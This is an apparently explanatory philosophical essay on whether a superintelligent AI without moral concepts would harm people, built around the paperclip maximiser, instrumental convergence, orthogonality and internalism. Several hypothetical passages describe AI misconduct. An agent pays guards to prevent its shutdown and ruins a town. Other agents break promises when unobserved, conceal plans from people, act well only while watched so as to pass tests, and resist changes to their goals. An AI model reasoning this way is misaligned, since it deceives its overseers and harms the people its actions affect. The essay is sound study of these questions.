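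A similar calculation could lead the agent to act generously. If healthier workers would make another 15 paperclips, plan C would yield 105, and the agent would build the hospital as long as the 20% risk remained. If the hospital brought no such benefit, the agent might reduce the risk instead. Suppose hiring guards would lower output by 5 paperclips and cut the chance of a stoppage to 2%. Plan B would then be worth 0.98 × 105, or about 103 paperclips, so the agent would hire the guards and ruin the town. Lawsuits and protests restrain such an agent only until it finds a way around them that sacrifices little output.

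### Indifference, guilt and promises

An agent that ruins a town to make ten more paperclips has no ill will toward the people who live there. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's aphorism that an AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes this story and objects that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so primitively. That is a good reason to doubt the story as a forecast, but the story still illustrates how a machine could pursue a benevolent-sounding goal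 without any concept of harm.

The agent wouldn't feel guilty either, because guilt involves judging that one has done wrong. If plan B fails, the agent can work out that plan A would have yielded 100 more paperclips and raise its estimate of the risk next time. But that only corrects a forecast, and if plan B succeeds and the town dies, the agent has nothing to correct. People sometimes compare such a machine to a psychopath, though a psychopath wants many of the same things as everyone else.

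A capable system without moral concepts would keep its promises only as long as doing so served its goal. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips, and it owes a supplier money that could buy 5 of them. It would pay if defaulting would lose it trade worth 40 paperclips, but not if the supplier was about to close and nobody else would hear of the default.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom points out that suppliers might refuse to deal with the agent at all if they foresaw that it wouldn't pay a supplier who was closing down. The agent could therefore gain by making it one of its final goals to honour commitments, and by letting others verify the change. It would then pay even a supplier who was closing down. But if others couldn't inspect the agent's goals, a long record of honest dealing would be poor evidence that it had made the change. Bostrom also describes a machine that wants only to calculate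 decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while that yields the most decimals, but its behaviour takes "a sinister turn" when it expects to get more by destroying humanity.

### Survival, stable goals and resources

Hiring guards, as in the example, is an instrumental goal, and an agent that wanted stamps instead of paperclips might do it too. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so we can predict that many intelligent agents will pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them.

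Survival is the easiest to explain. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A machine can act on this without fearing death. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so an AI might not mind losing one particular copy. It would have more reason to protect its goal, because a copy with a different goal would make no paperclips. He had already applied the same reasoning to kindness in the 2003 paper, observing that a true friend wants to go on caring about you. A benevolent AI would have as much reason as a paperclip maximiser to resist a change of goals.

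Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent would use. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using resources had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking.

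He doesn't think more expansion or intelligence is always better, though. Competition can make expansion not worthwhile, and intelligence has drawbacks. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Some experimental evidence links pursuing rewards to seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a study in which language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. But games may reward power more consistently than most tasks do.

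### Objections to instrumental convergence

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and amass resources, since that would delay the milk. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

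To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines drawing an AI's desires at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. But he finds three biases. The AI tends to favour options that leave less to chance, and in many decisions it tends to keep its present desires. It also tends to choose options that lead to further choices. For example, a game might offer ten different prizes, one a day, and end when the AI takes one. Because the AI's desires are random, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the AI will probably wait.

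These biases don't amount to an urge to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can choose to stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and lives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is likely to play, other things being equal, because playing can lead to more choices.

Gallow's results apply to an agent whose desires are completely unknown. A paperclip maximiser has a known, open-ended goal, and metal, energy and time would help it in nearly every situation. His argument therefore does more damage to the claim that any superintelligence would hoard resources than to the claim that a paperclip maximiser would.

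Thorstad argues that the thesis runs together three claims of very different strength: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival. An agent may have several goals of different weights, so it won't necessarily pursue survival just because survival would serve one of them.

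The bank example is less reassuring about an agent without moral concepts, because it wouldn't have Thorstad's reasons for leaving the bank alone. Such an agent might still have several goals. If it valued both paperclips and quiet, it might reject plan B because the pumps were too loud. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a machine with only one goal would never leave a small niche, since intelligence needs a plurality of values to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world. Even if that is true, paperclips and quiet are a plurality of values, and they would give the agent no reason to spare the town if the pumps were quieter.

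Other researchers have tried to prove convergence mathematically. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either enter a room, where it can move between several states, or shut down and stay in a single state for ever. However rewards are assigned to these states, most ways of shuffling them put the highest reward in the room, because more of the states are there. Counted this way, most goals are better served by staying switched on.

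Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same counting method now implies that most goals favour Dreamland. Either engineers have an easy way to make dangerous AIs harmless, or the method is a poor guide to what agents will do, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and shutting down. This is a strong objection to deriving an AI's behaviour from a count of possible goals. The paperclip maximiser example doesn't rely on such a count, since the agent's goal is known and neither shutting down nor counting sheep would produce a paperclip.

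Another objection concerns the claim that agents will protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints as planned on the first day, and by the second she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has.

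A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that Marian is wrong to decide not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Other readers point out that the answer depends on how far ahead an agent looks. If two actions each make 10 paperclips today, but one also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes, an agent that scores only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either. An agent that uses its present goal to score the whole future will avoid the action that changes its goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser looks ahead in this way, so it would protect its goal whether or not rationality requires it to.

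In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of convergence. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility and have randomly generated utility functions, and shows that power is a convergent goal on several definitions of power. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. If one option gives an agent a fortune and another gives it an army, which makes it more powerful can depend on its goals. The convergence thesis predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let it achieve almost any goal. Tarsney's result therefore gives little guidance about a paperclip machine in an ordinary factory, but more about one that could take over the world.

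### Predicting people's moral reactions

The three-plan example gives the agent the 20% risk, but a real agent would have to estimate it by predicting what the townspeople would do. If their river dried up in a drought, they might dig wells or move away. If a factory drained it, they would lose the same amount of water, but they might also sue, picket, or break in and smash the pumps. An agent that measured only the water lost would predict the same reaction to both events. It would predict more accurately if it also considered who caused the loss, whether they meant to, and whether they gave any warning or compensation. A variable that combined these factors and rose with people's resentment would be close to a concept of what people call wrong.

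Engineers might find this variable labelled "4,117", or spread across thousands of numbers with no label. If it correctly predicted which acts people would condemn, including unfamiliar ones, the agent would have a descriptive grasp of morality, whatever the variable was called. But the variable would affect the agent's choices only by changing its forecasts, such as the probability that someone would stop the factory.

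The agent could sometimes manage with a simpler model of people. If records showed that one in five factories near towns closed early because of local opposition, it could use that figure without knowing anything about resentment. But it would run into trouble if it tried something the records didn't cover, such as bribing the town council. An agent much more powerful than people might ignore their reactions altogether. AIXI, with its unlimited computing power, could in principle predict a town's behavior by simulating every particle in it, without a separate variable for resentment. It could still predict what people would call evil from what the simulated townspeople said.

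An agent that had to employ people, bargain with them or deceive them in unfamiliar situations could hardly manage without some equivalent of an understanding of what people consider right and wrong. Deception is especially demanding, because the agent has to know which plans people would object to before it can hide those plans. If it had learned from human writing, it would have seen plenty of examples.

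### Malicious agents and predictors without goals

To set out to harm people, a malicious agent needs a concept of harm, which the paperclip maximiser can do without. A crude concept might cover only physical injuries such as broken bones. A subtler one would also cover having a diary read aloud, which some people would find worse than a broken arm. The agent wouldn't necessarily need the concept of evil, since a machine that maximised pain signals in human nerves might behave like a torturer while having only a biological concept of pain. But to want something because it is bad, an agent must have some idea of badness, which is why McGinn doubts that most animals are evil.

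Malicious and indifferent agents also respond differently to offers. When there is no risk of a stoppage, plan B is worth 10 paperclips more than plan A, so the townspeople could save themselves by offering the maximiser 11 paperclips to choose A. An agent that wanted only to ruin them would refuse any number of paperclips.

Gallow also wonders why an intelligent machine must want anything. Perhaps it could play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without desiring to. A formal example is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1960. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that Hutter built AIXI by extending this method to an agent that acts to gain reward. Without the rewards and the choice of actions, the predictor can be just as accurate, but it pursues nothing. Given the three plans, it could forecast the paperclips, the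 ruined town and the chance of a stoppage without preferring any plan.

Such a predictor can still become part of an agent. Tarsney observes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but developers can embed them in software that takes a user's objective, gets a plan from the model and carries it out. If the objective were making paperclips, the combined system might choose plan B even though the model inside it had no goals of its own.

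### Telling these systems apart

An experimenter could learn a lot by changing what plan B offers. In the table, plan A always yields 100 paperclips and harms no one. The caring agent wants paperclips but cares more about the town, and the malicious agent wants only to ruin the town.

| Plan B ruins the town and… | Indifferent maximiser | Caring agent | Malicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yields 110 paperclips for certain | B | A | B |
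| yields 110, with a 20% chance of none | A | A | B |
| yields 99 for certain | A | A | B |

The maximiser would ruin the town whenever that served its goal and spare it otherwise, while the caring agent would always spare it and the malicious agent would always ruin it. A pure predictor would forecast in every row and choose neither plan. To test whether any of these systems understood what people consider right and wrong, the experimenter could describe an unfamiliar kind of betrayal and ask who would be angry, and with whom.

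Choosing A in the first row wouldn't prove that an agent had a moral concept, because a designer might have included a penalty for damaged towns. A better test would use a harm the designer hadn't thought of, such as a plan that left every building standing but used forged letters to turn the residents against one another.

A clever maximiser could also defeat the first test. If it suspected that engineers would shut it down for choosing B, B would again be risky, so it would choose A. The experimenter would need either to make the system sure that nobody was watching or to find a way to look inside it. If engineers could alter its model so that it still predicted the ruin of the town but no longer expected anyone to object or interfere, the maximiser would switch to B, while the caring agent would still choose A.

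## The view that a superintelligence would discover what is good and pursue it

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) reports in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that people new to the subject often suggest some version of the idea that an unknown principle of nature might ensure that any sufficiently intelligent creature will discover objective morality and act on it. One might then expect a clever machine to realize eventually that making paperclips isn't worth destroying a town. Häggström guesses that no such principle exists, but he doesn't find the idea implausible enough to rule out.

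Dung retells a historical argument for this view from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, and most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler. Dung names Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. If intelligence helped these people see what was wrong with Nazism, a superintelligence ought to see that exterminating humanity is wrong. But many of the scientists who left, including Einstein, were Jewish, so they didn't need exceptional intelligence to object to Hitler.

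### The argument in steps

The philosophical version of the idea has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would act well.

The first premise is moral realism. If it is correct, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, a leading opponent, thought that people who call something wrong are trying to state a fact of this kind, but that no such facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) likens moral talk, on his view, to talk about unicorns.

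Even if there are moral truths, a superintelligence might not be able to find them. Evolution may have given people whatever moral beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that such arguments cause trouble even for stating the problem of giving AI the right values. A machine that learned its ethics from human writing could inherit our mistakes.

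A moral realist can answer that a superintelligence would know many truths that nobody can see or touch, such as that there are infinitely many primes, and that it might discover moral truths by reasoning too. However, denying that there are infinitely many primes leads to a contradiction, and it isn't obvious that wanting only paperclips does.

The third premise is internalism. Danielle Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* gives an example that makes it attractive. Just before the polls close on election day, you convince a friend that he morally ought to vote. He agrees, then says he's going home to bed. When you ask whether he'll vote first, he replies that he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive. Most people would suspect that he hadn't really accepted the point. Externalists think he may have, because they hold that a moral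 judgement motivates people only with the help of something else, such as a desire to do what is right, which the friend may lack.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because some motivation may not be enough. If ruining the town would yield ten extra paperclips, and the machine's judgement that this is wrong deters it only as much as losing five paperclips would, it will ruin the town. Plato, as Mackie read him, thought knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers don't accept anything so strong.

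In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström therefore combines moral realism with the claims that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth and that any such agent who has learned it must act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order." He remarks that the universe would be beautifully benign if it were true, because the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives towards the good. He is sceptical, though he had already included moral realism among the challenges to Bostrom's theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

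### How many philosophers accept the premises

Each premise is fairly popular on its own. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, for the views of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether anyone can know it. Of these specialists, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. Philosophers in general were about as divided on motivation, with 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism among 1,429 respondents, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* page.

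Probably fewer than 27% of metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. About 65% accept realism and 41% accept internalism, so if the two views were unrelated, about 27% would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung warns that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the real figure lower.

The two views tend not to go together, for a well-known reason. If moral judgements always motivate, as internalists believe, and beliefs alone never do, as Hume held, then moral judgements aren't beliefs but expressions of something more like an attitude, and there are no moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. To avoid this conclusion, some realists, including Railton, give up internalism. Others, including John McDowell, reject Hume's theory and allow that a belief can motivate by itself.

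Michael Smith accepts both internalism and a refined version of Hume's theory, and remains a realist. He thinks that the right act is the one we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, so anyone who believes an act is right will want to do it, insofar as they are rational. This comes close to what the argument needs, but being rational in Smith's sense requires more than skill at prediction and planning, which might be all a machine has.

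The argument also needs all of its premises to be true, so doubt about any of them lowers confidence in the conclusion. Suppose someone is 65% confident in realism, 90% confident that a superintelligence would know the moral truth if there is one, 30% confident that this knowledge would motivate the machine at all, and 50% confident that, if it did, this motivation would outweigh the machine's other motives. Her confidence in the whole argument should be 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 9%. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, is inclined to accept a version of the argument but admits there are decent objections to both realism and internalism. Häggström concludes that the argument should lower people's estimate of the danger from AI, but not to zero.

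### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) reach a similar conclusion without a formal theory of motivation. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that people who warn of a catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. It means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, in the prediction that a superintelligence would escape human control, but only skill at achieving a given goal in the claim that it could have any goal. Human beings can step back from what they are doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game and let the child win, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind with far greater general intelligence couldn't do the same.

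They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual warnings, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet on the same account, it would apparently never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They write that the line between what it could and couldn't work out "seems to be arbitrary."

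Häggström replies that this argument confuses being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would keep it from concluding that it is. Whether it would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false whenever killing everyone makes no difference to the number of wins. If "bad" means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments", the machine could easily see that the claim is true and still find it irrelevant to its goal of winning at Go.

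A machine that reflected on its goals would also need a standard for comparing them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the one it has. Dung likewise agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence would probably be able to revise its final goals, but argues that it might have no motive to do so.

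An AI can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it does, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

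Häggström's *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020) summarises related cases in which an AI changes its goals to bargain better or resist blackmail. AIs in fierce competition might even end up with nearly the same goals. But they would have adopted those goals for their effect on other agents, and the goals would not necessarily be good.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had maximising paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent mind can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which is false if the Tall Order is true.

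People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, for example when they lose their faith or give up a career to look after a parent. Dung offers two explanations of why an AI might be different. The first is that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. A hunger striker still wants food, which supports Dung's point about drives, but the decision not to eat shows that a moral judgement can override one. Dung's second explanation is that many AI systems get their final goals from a reward function, which engineers choose separately from the system's reasoning. If so, intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they aren't in people.

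### Learning morality along with everything else

Railton suggests that moral and factual learning depend on each other, based partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. This doesn't require internalism, which he rejects. He thinks that if the two kinds of learning have a common root, sensitivity to ethics "could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence". Engineers might then be unable to remove it without damaging the system's other abilities.

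Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral, so his view is compatible with the letter of the orthogonality thesis. Dung acknowledges that it would go against the spirit of the thesis if superintelligent systems nearly always turned out moral, but he replies that a machine could excel at ethics without caring about it. Bostrom drew the same distinction in the paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser. He wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations.

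Bostrom suggested that a strong enough standing desire could outweigh a machine's moral beliefs. Some realists object that engineers no longer write desires into an AI; they train it and see what motivations result. On this view, a mind produced by training may have no fixed desire that reasoning couldn't override. Similarly, evolution selected human beings for having as many surviving descendants as possible, yet people use contraception, adopt strangers' children and take vows of celibacy.

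Nobody writes a trained machine's goals into it directly, which is a good reason to doubt that it would want exactly what its designers rewarded, but a weaker reason to expect that it would listen to moral argument. Nobody wrote a fear of heights into people either, and many of them can't reason their way out of it. Training can produce strong desires as well as weak ones, and a machine trained to make paperclips might end up wanting something equally arbitrary, such as staples, instead of what is good.

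### The amoralist and words in inverted commas

Internalists hold that moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation. Dung interprets this as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that moral judgements will cause people to act, and so thinks it is a mistake to see internalism as firmer support for the view that a superintelligence would pursue what is good. Similarly, a bachelor is unmarried by definition, but he can still marry, after which he no longer counts as a bachelor.

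The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but is unmoved by them. Bromwich discusses an example by the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. Virginia, who has risked her own social position for such a stranger, tells him that he has a moral obligation to help. He readily agrees, but says that he just doesn't care to concern himself with such things, and that the sacrifice isn't really the issue. He later shows no regret. Externalists accept the story as told and conclude that Patrick judges that he ought to help but has no motivation to.

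Internalists usually answer that Patrick either has some motivation that other desires outweigh, or hasn't made a genuine judgement. The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought people like Patrick use moral words in "inverted commas". An unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the court that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

Real cases haven't settled the dispute. The philosopher Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, who reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act accordingly. She took them to be counterexamples to internalism. Critics replied that these patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong, or do have some motivation. Since the two sides disagree about what would count as a moral judgement,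 more observations of the patients may not help.

Dung applies the internalist answer to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists can accept that such a machine could exist, as long as they deny that its statement was a sincere moral judgement, a response Dung calls "not comforting."

He makes his task harder than necessary by assuming the strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Many internalists hold a weaker view, such as that this connection exists only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, in which case its sincere moral judgements might not motivate it.

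### Whether an unmoved superintelligence would have the concept

If strong internalism is true, a superintelligence could not judge that killing is wrong without some motivation not to kill. Since knowing that killing is wrong requires judging that it is, the machine could not know this without that motivation either. We therefore can't assume that it would know the moral truth and then infer that it would care, because we would have to establish that it cares before we could say that it knows. If internalism is false, the machine could acquire moral knowledge much more easily, but that knowledge would not guarantee any motivation.

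A realist might reply that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in practically every field, including ethics, so a machine that couldn't make moral judgements wouldn't qualify. People can use the word that way, but a machine that surpassed humanity in everything except sincere moral judgement could still take over the world.

Philosophers have proposed several forms of internalism to deal with different amoralists, and they give different verdicts on an indifferent machine:

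| View | What a genuine moral judgement requires | Could an unmoved superintelligence judge that killing is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Some motivation to act on it | No |
| Conditional internalism | Motivation, if the judge is (for example) practically rational | Yes, if it doesn't meet the condition |
| Deferred internalism | Motivation that accompanies this judgement or a related one | Yes, if some of its related judgements motivated it |
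| Communal internalism | Beliefs of this kind motivate members of the judge's community | Yes, if it belongs to a community that cares |
| Externalism | No motivation | Yes |

Deferred internalism fits a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman spends 20 years helping the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. Then she decides she has done enough and loses her motivation, though she still thinks people ought to help and isn't depressed. It seems odd to say she no longer understands the word "ought". By the same reasoning, a machine that once cared about people but lost that concern through retraining might still make real moral judgements. A machine that had never cared about anything but paperclips couldn't make them under deferred internalism, though on the communal view it might if it lived among people.

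Bromwich gives the best case for saying that a mind unmoved by morality could lack the concept altogether. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man, whom she names Albert, who can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone. Albert has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under considerable weight, and that everyone else is deluded about sitting on them. He doesn't understand what a sofa is, even though he can identify one. In the same way, an amoralist's skill at sorting right from wrong doesn't prove that he understands morality.

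Albert's strange remarks about sofas give him away, but a superintelligence without moral motivation might say nothing strange about morality. It could explain why betrayal is worse than carelessness, judge a new case correctly and find the flaw in a professor's argument. Bromwich recognises this difference and replies that internalists can use other theories of what moral judgements are to explain why motivation matters. One such theory is that moral judgements are attitudes rather than beliefs. That explanation doesn't help anyone who hopes the machine will discover moral truths, since realists think that moral judgements are beliefs.

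If strong internalism is true, then, an indifferent superintelligence would understand morality only descriptively and would never judge an act to be evil. On externalism, it could have the full concept of evil, sincerely judge acts to be evil, and ignore those judgements, though the townspeople downstream of its factory couldn't tell which was the case.

### If the moral truth is unwelcome

A superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might still be bad for humans. Häggström discusses an example of Bostrom's in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine might kill everyone by converting all the matter it could reach into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

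Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine gets almost the whole accessible universe and people keep the Milky Way as a preserve. He thinks one could choose this and still place great weight on morality. Häggström doubts it, because if the preserve supports 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, then by the moral standard in question, creating it is far worse than any other wrong ever done on Earth. He admits that he would be drawn to the preserve too. If the Tall Order is true, though, people may not get to choose, because the machine would do what morality required whatever its designers preferred.

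He also describes a bleaker possibility, that every sentient creature suffers more than it enjoys and evolution has deluded people about how happy they are. A machine that was a perfect hedonistic utilitarian would then try to exterminate all sentient life. Müller and Cannon accept that human extinction could be the best outcome, but doubt that it would then make sense to call it a risk. Dung thinks people probably ought not to resist in such a case.

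### Testing for independent moral discovery

Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing all possible final goals as points on a map, and an AI's goal as a marker that may move as the AI reflects. The marker could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas every marker would end up in the same place if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of resting places, some much better than others, in which case engineers would have to give the AI an initial goal close enough to a good one.

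Researchers could test whether reasoning can lead to moral conclusions by itself. They would build an AI that understands the world but has no moral goals, and have it consider whether anything is worth pursuing. If it concluded that conscious experience has value and that reducing suffering is better than increasing it, that would be some evidence that it can. A single AI wouldn't settle the question, so the researchers would repeat the experiment with different designs and starting knowledge. If most of the AIs concluded that nothing is valuable, it would seem more likely that morality depends on human feelings and upbringing.

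Keeping morality out of the training material would be the hard part. An AI that had read human writing might merely repeat what people think. Removing books on ethics wouldn't be enough, because novels, news reports and even dictionaries are full of words like "victim" and "betray". If the researchers removed everything that implied approval or disapproval, the AI might learn almost nothing about people, even if it still learned a lot about subjects like chemistry.

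The AIs might also agree because keeping promises and sharing gains often benefit whoever does them, so AIs that reasoned only from trade and game theory might all recommend both. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that they had discovered what is good if they objected to cruelty that did the perpetrator no harm, such as tormenting an animal that could neither retaliate nor bargain.

The researchers would then have to check whether the conclusions affected what the AIs did. They could take an AI that had called suffering bad and offer it a plan that would serve its other goals slightly better but cause a great deal of suffering, making sure it expected no punishment for accepting. If it refused, and nobody had trained it to refuse, that would be evidence that discovering what is good leads a mind to pursue it. If it accepted and still called the suffering bad, externalists would regard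 it as an artificial Patrick, while internalists would say that it had never made a moral judgement.

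## The view that any agent that plans already has a concept of what ought to be done

According to some philosophers, a machine that compares three plans and picks one has already had a thought about what ought to be done. If they are right, even a paperclip maximiser has a normative concept, meaning a concept of what someone ought to do, believe or feel, as opposed to what is the case. But normative concepts needn't be moral. A chess player who thinks she ought to castle before she attacks isn't making a moral judgement. So even if thinking requires normative concepts, an AI might be able to think without moral ones.

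### Settling what to do

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, begins with biology. Genes build organisms that keep track of their surroundings, but knowing where a lion is doesn't help an animal that tries to pet it. The main questions a living thing faces are therefore about what to do. Most animals never address these questions in any full sense, and a dog simply chases the squirrel. People have language, so they can ask themselves what to do and accept or reject an answer. Gibbard thinks that when they settle on one, they have at least implicitly answered a question about what they ought to do. His argument has three steps:

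1. An agent that plans forms preferences among its options.
2. To settle on an option because one prefers it is to think that it is the thing to do.
3. To think that something is the thing to do is to think that one ought to do it.

Ties complicate this a little. In an old philosophical example, a donkey stands between two equally good piles of hay and will starve unless it picks one. It can pick the pile on the left without thinking that it ought to eat that one. Gibbard separates forming preferences from picking among options tied for best, and says that only the preferences involve an "ought". To believe that an option is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. You ought to do something if doing it is okay and not doing it isn't. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), he describes normative beliefs as states of planning, or restrictions on such states.

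Suppose a paperclip maximiser has two plans that would each yield 100 paperclips and a third that would yield 88. It tosses a coin to choose between the first two and never considers the third again. In Gibbard's terms, it seems to treat the first two plans as okay and the third as not okay.

The hardest step to apply to machines is the one from preferring an option to thinking it is the thing to do. Gibbard counts something as a plan only if we can interpret it as a thought to agree or disagree with. A woman who has ruled out driving home after three glasses of wine, for example, has done more than give driving a lower score, because she disagrees with a friend who thinks she should drive. Nobody disagrees with a thermostat, but the chess program AlphaZero is a harder case. It works out the best moves for its opponent as well as for itself, and Gibbard treats thinking about someone else's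 predicament as a kind of planning too, such as planning what to prefer if one were Brutus on the Ides of March.

But AlphaZero can't assess whether its own scores are trustworthy. Gibbard says that anyone who plans over time has to place some trust in earlier conclusions, including those with no further reason behind them. A smoker may count enjoyment as a reason to have a cigarette without being able to say why enjoyment counts as one. If he relies on that judgement tomorrow, he is treating it as trustworthy. A superintelligence that reviewed its old plans, argued about them with its engineers and reaffirmed some would be doing much the same. It is reasonable to think that machine has a concept of what is to be done, and to doubt that AlphaZero has one.

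Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, rejects the link between "ought" and deciding. He argues that even if there are facts about what we ought to do, knowing them doesn't settle what to do, and he suggests that it may not be necessary for settling it either. If so, a machine could make decisions without any thought about what it ought to do. Gibbard can reply that an "ought" thought, on his view, is itself a sort of decision rather than knowledge of such facts. This answers the objection but makes his conclusion less surprising, because every planner has "ought" thoughts if planning consists of them, as it does in Gibbard's sense of "ought".

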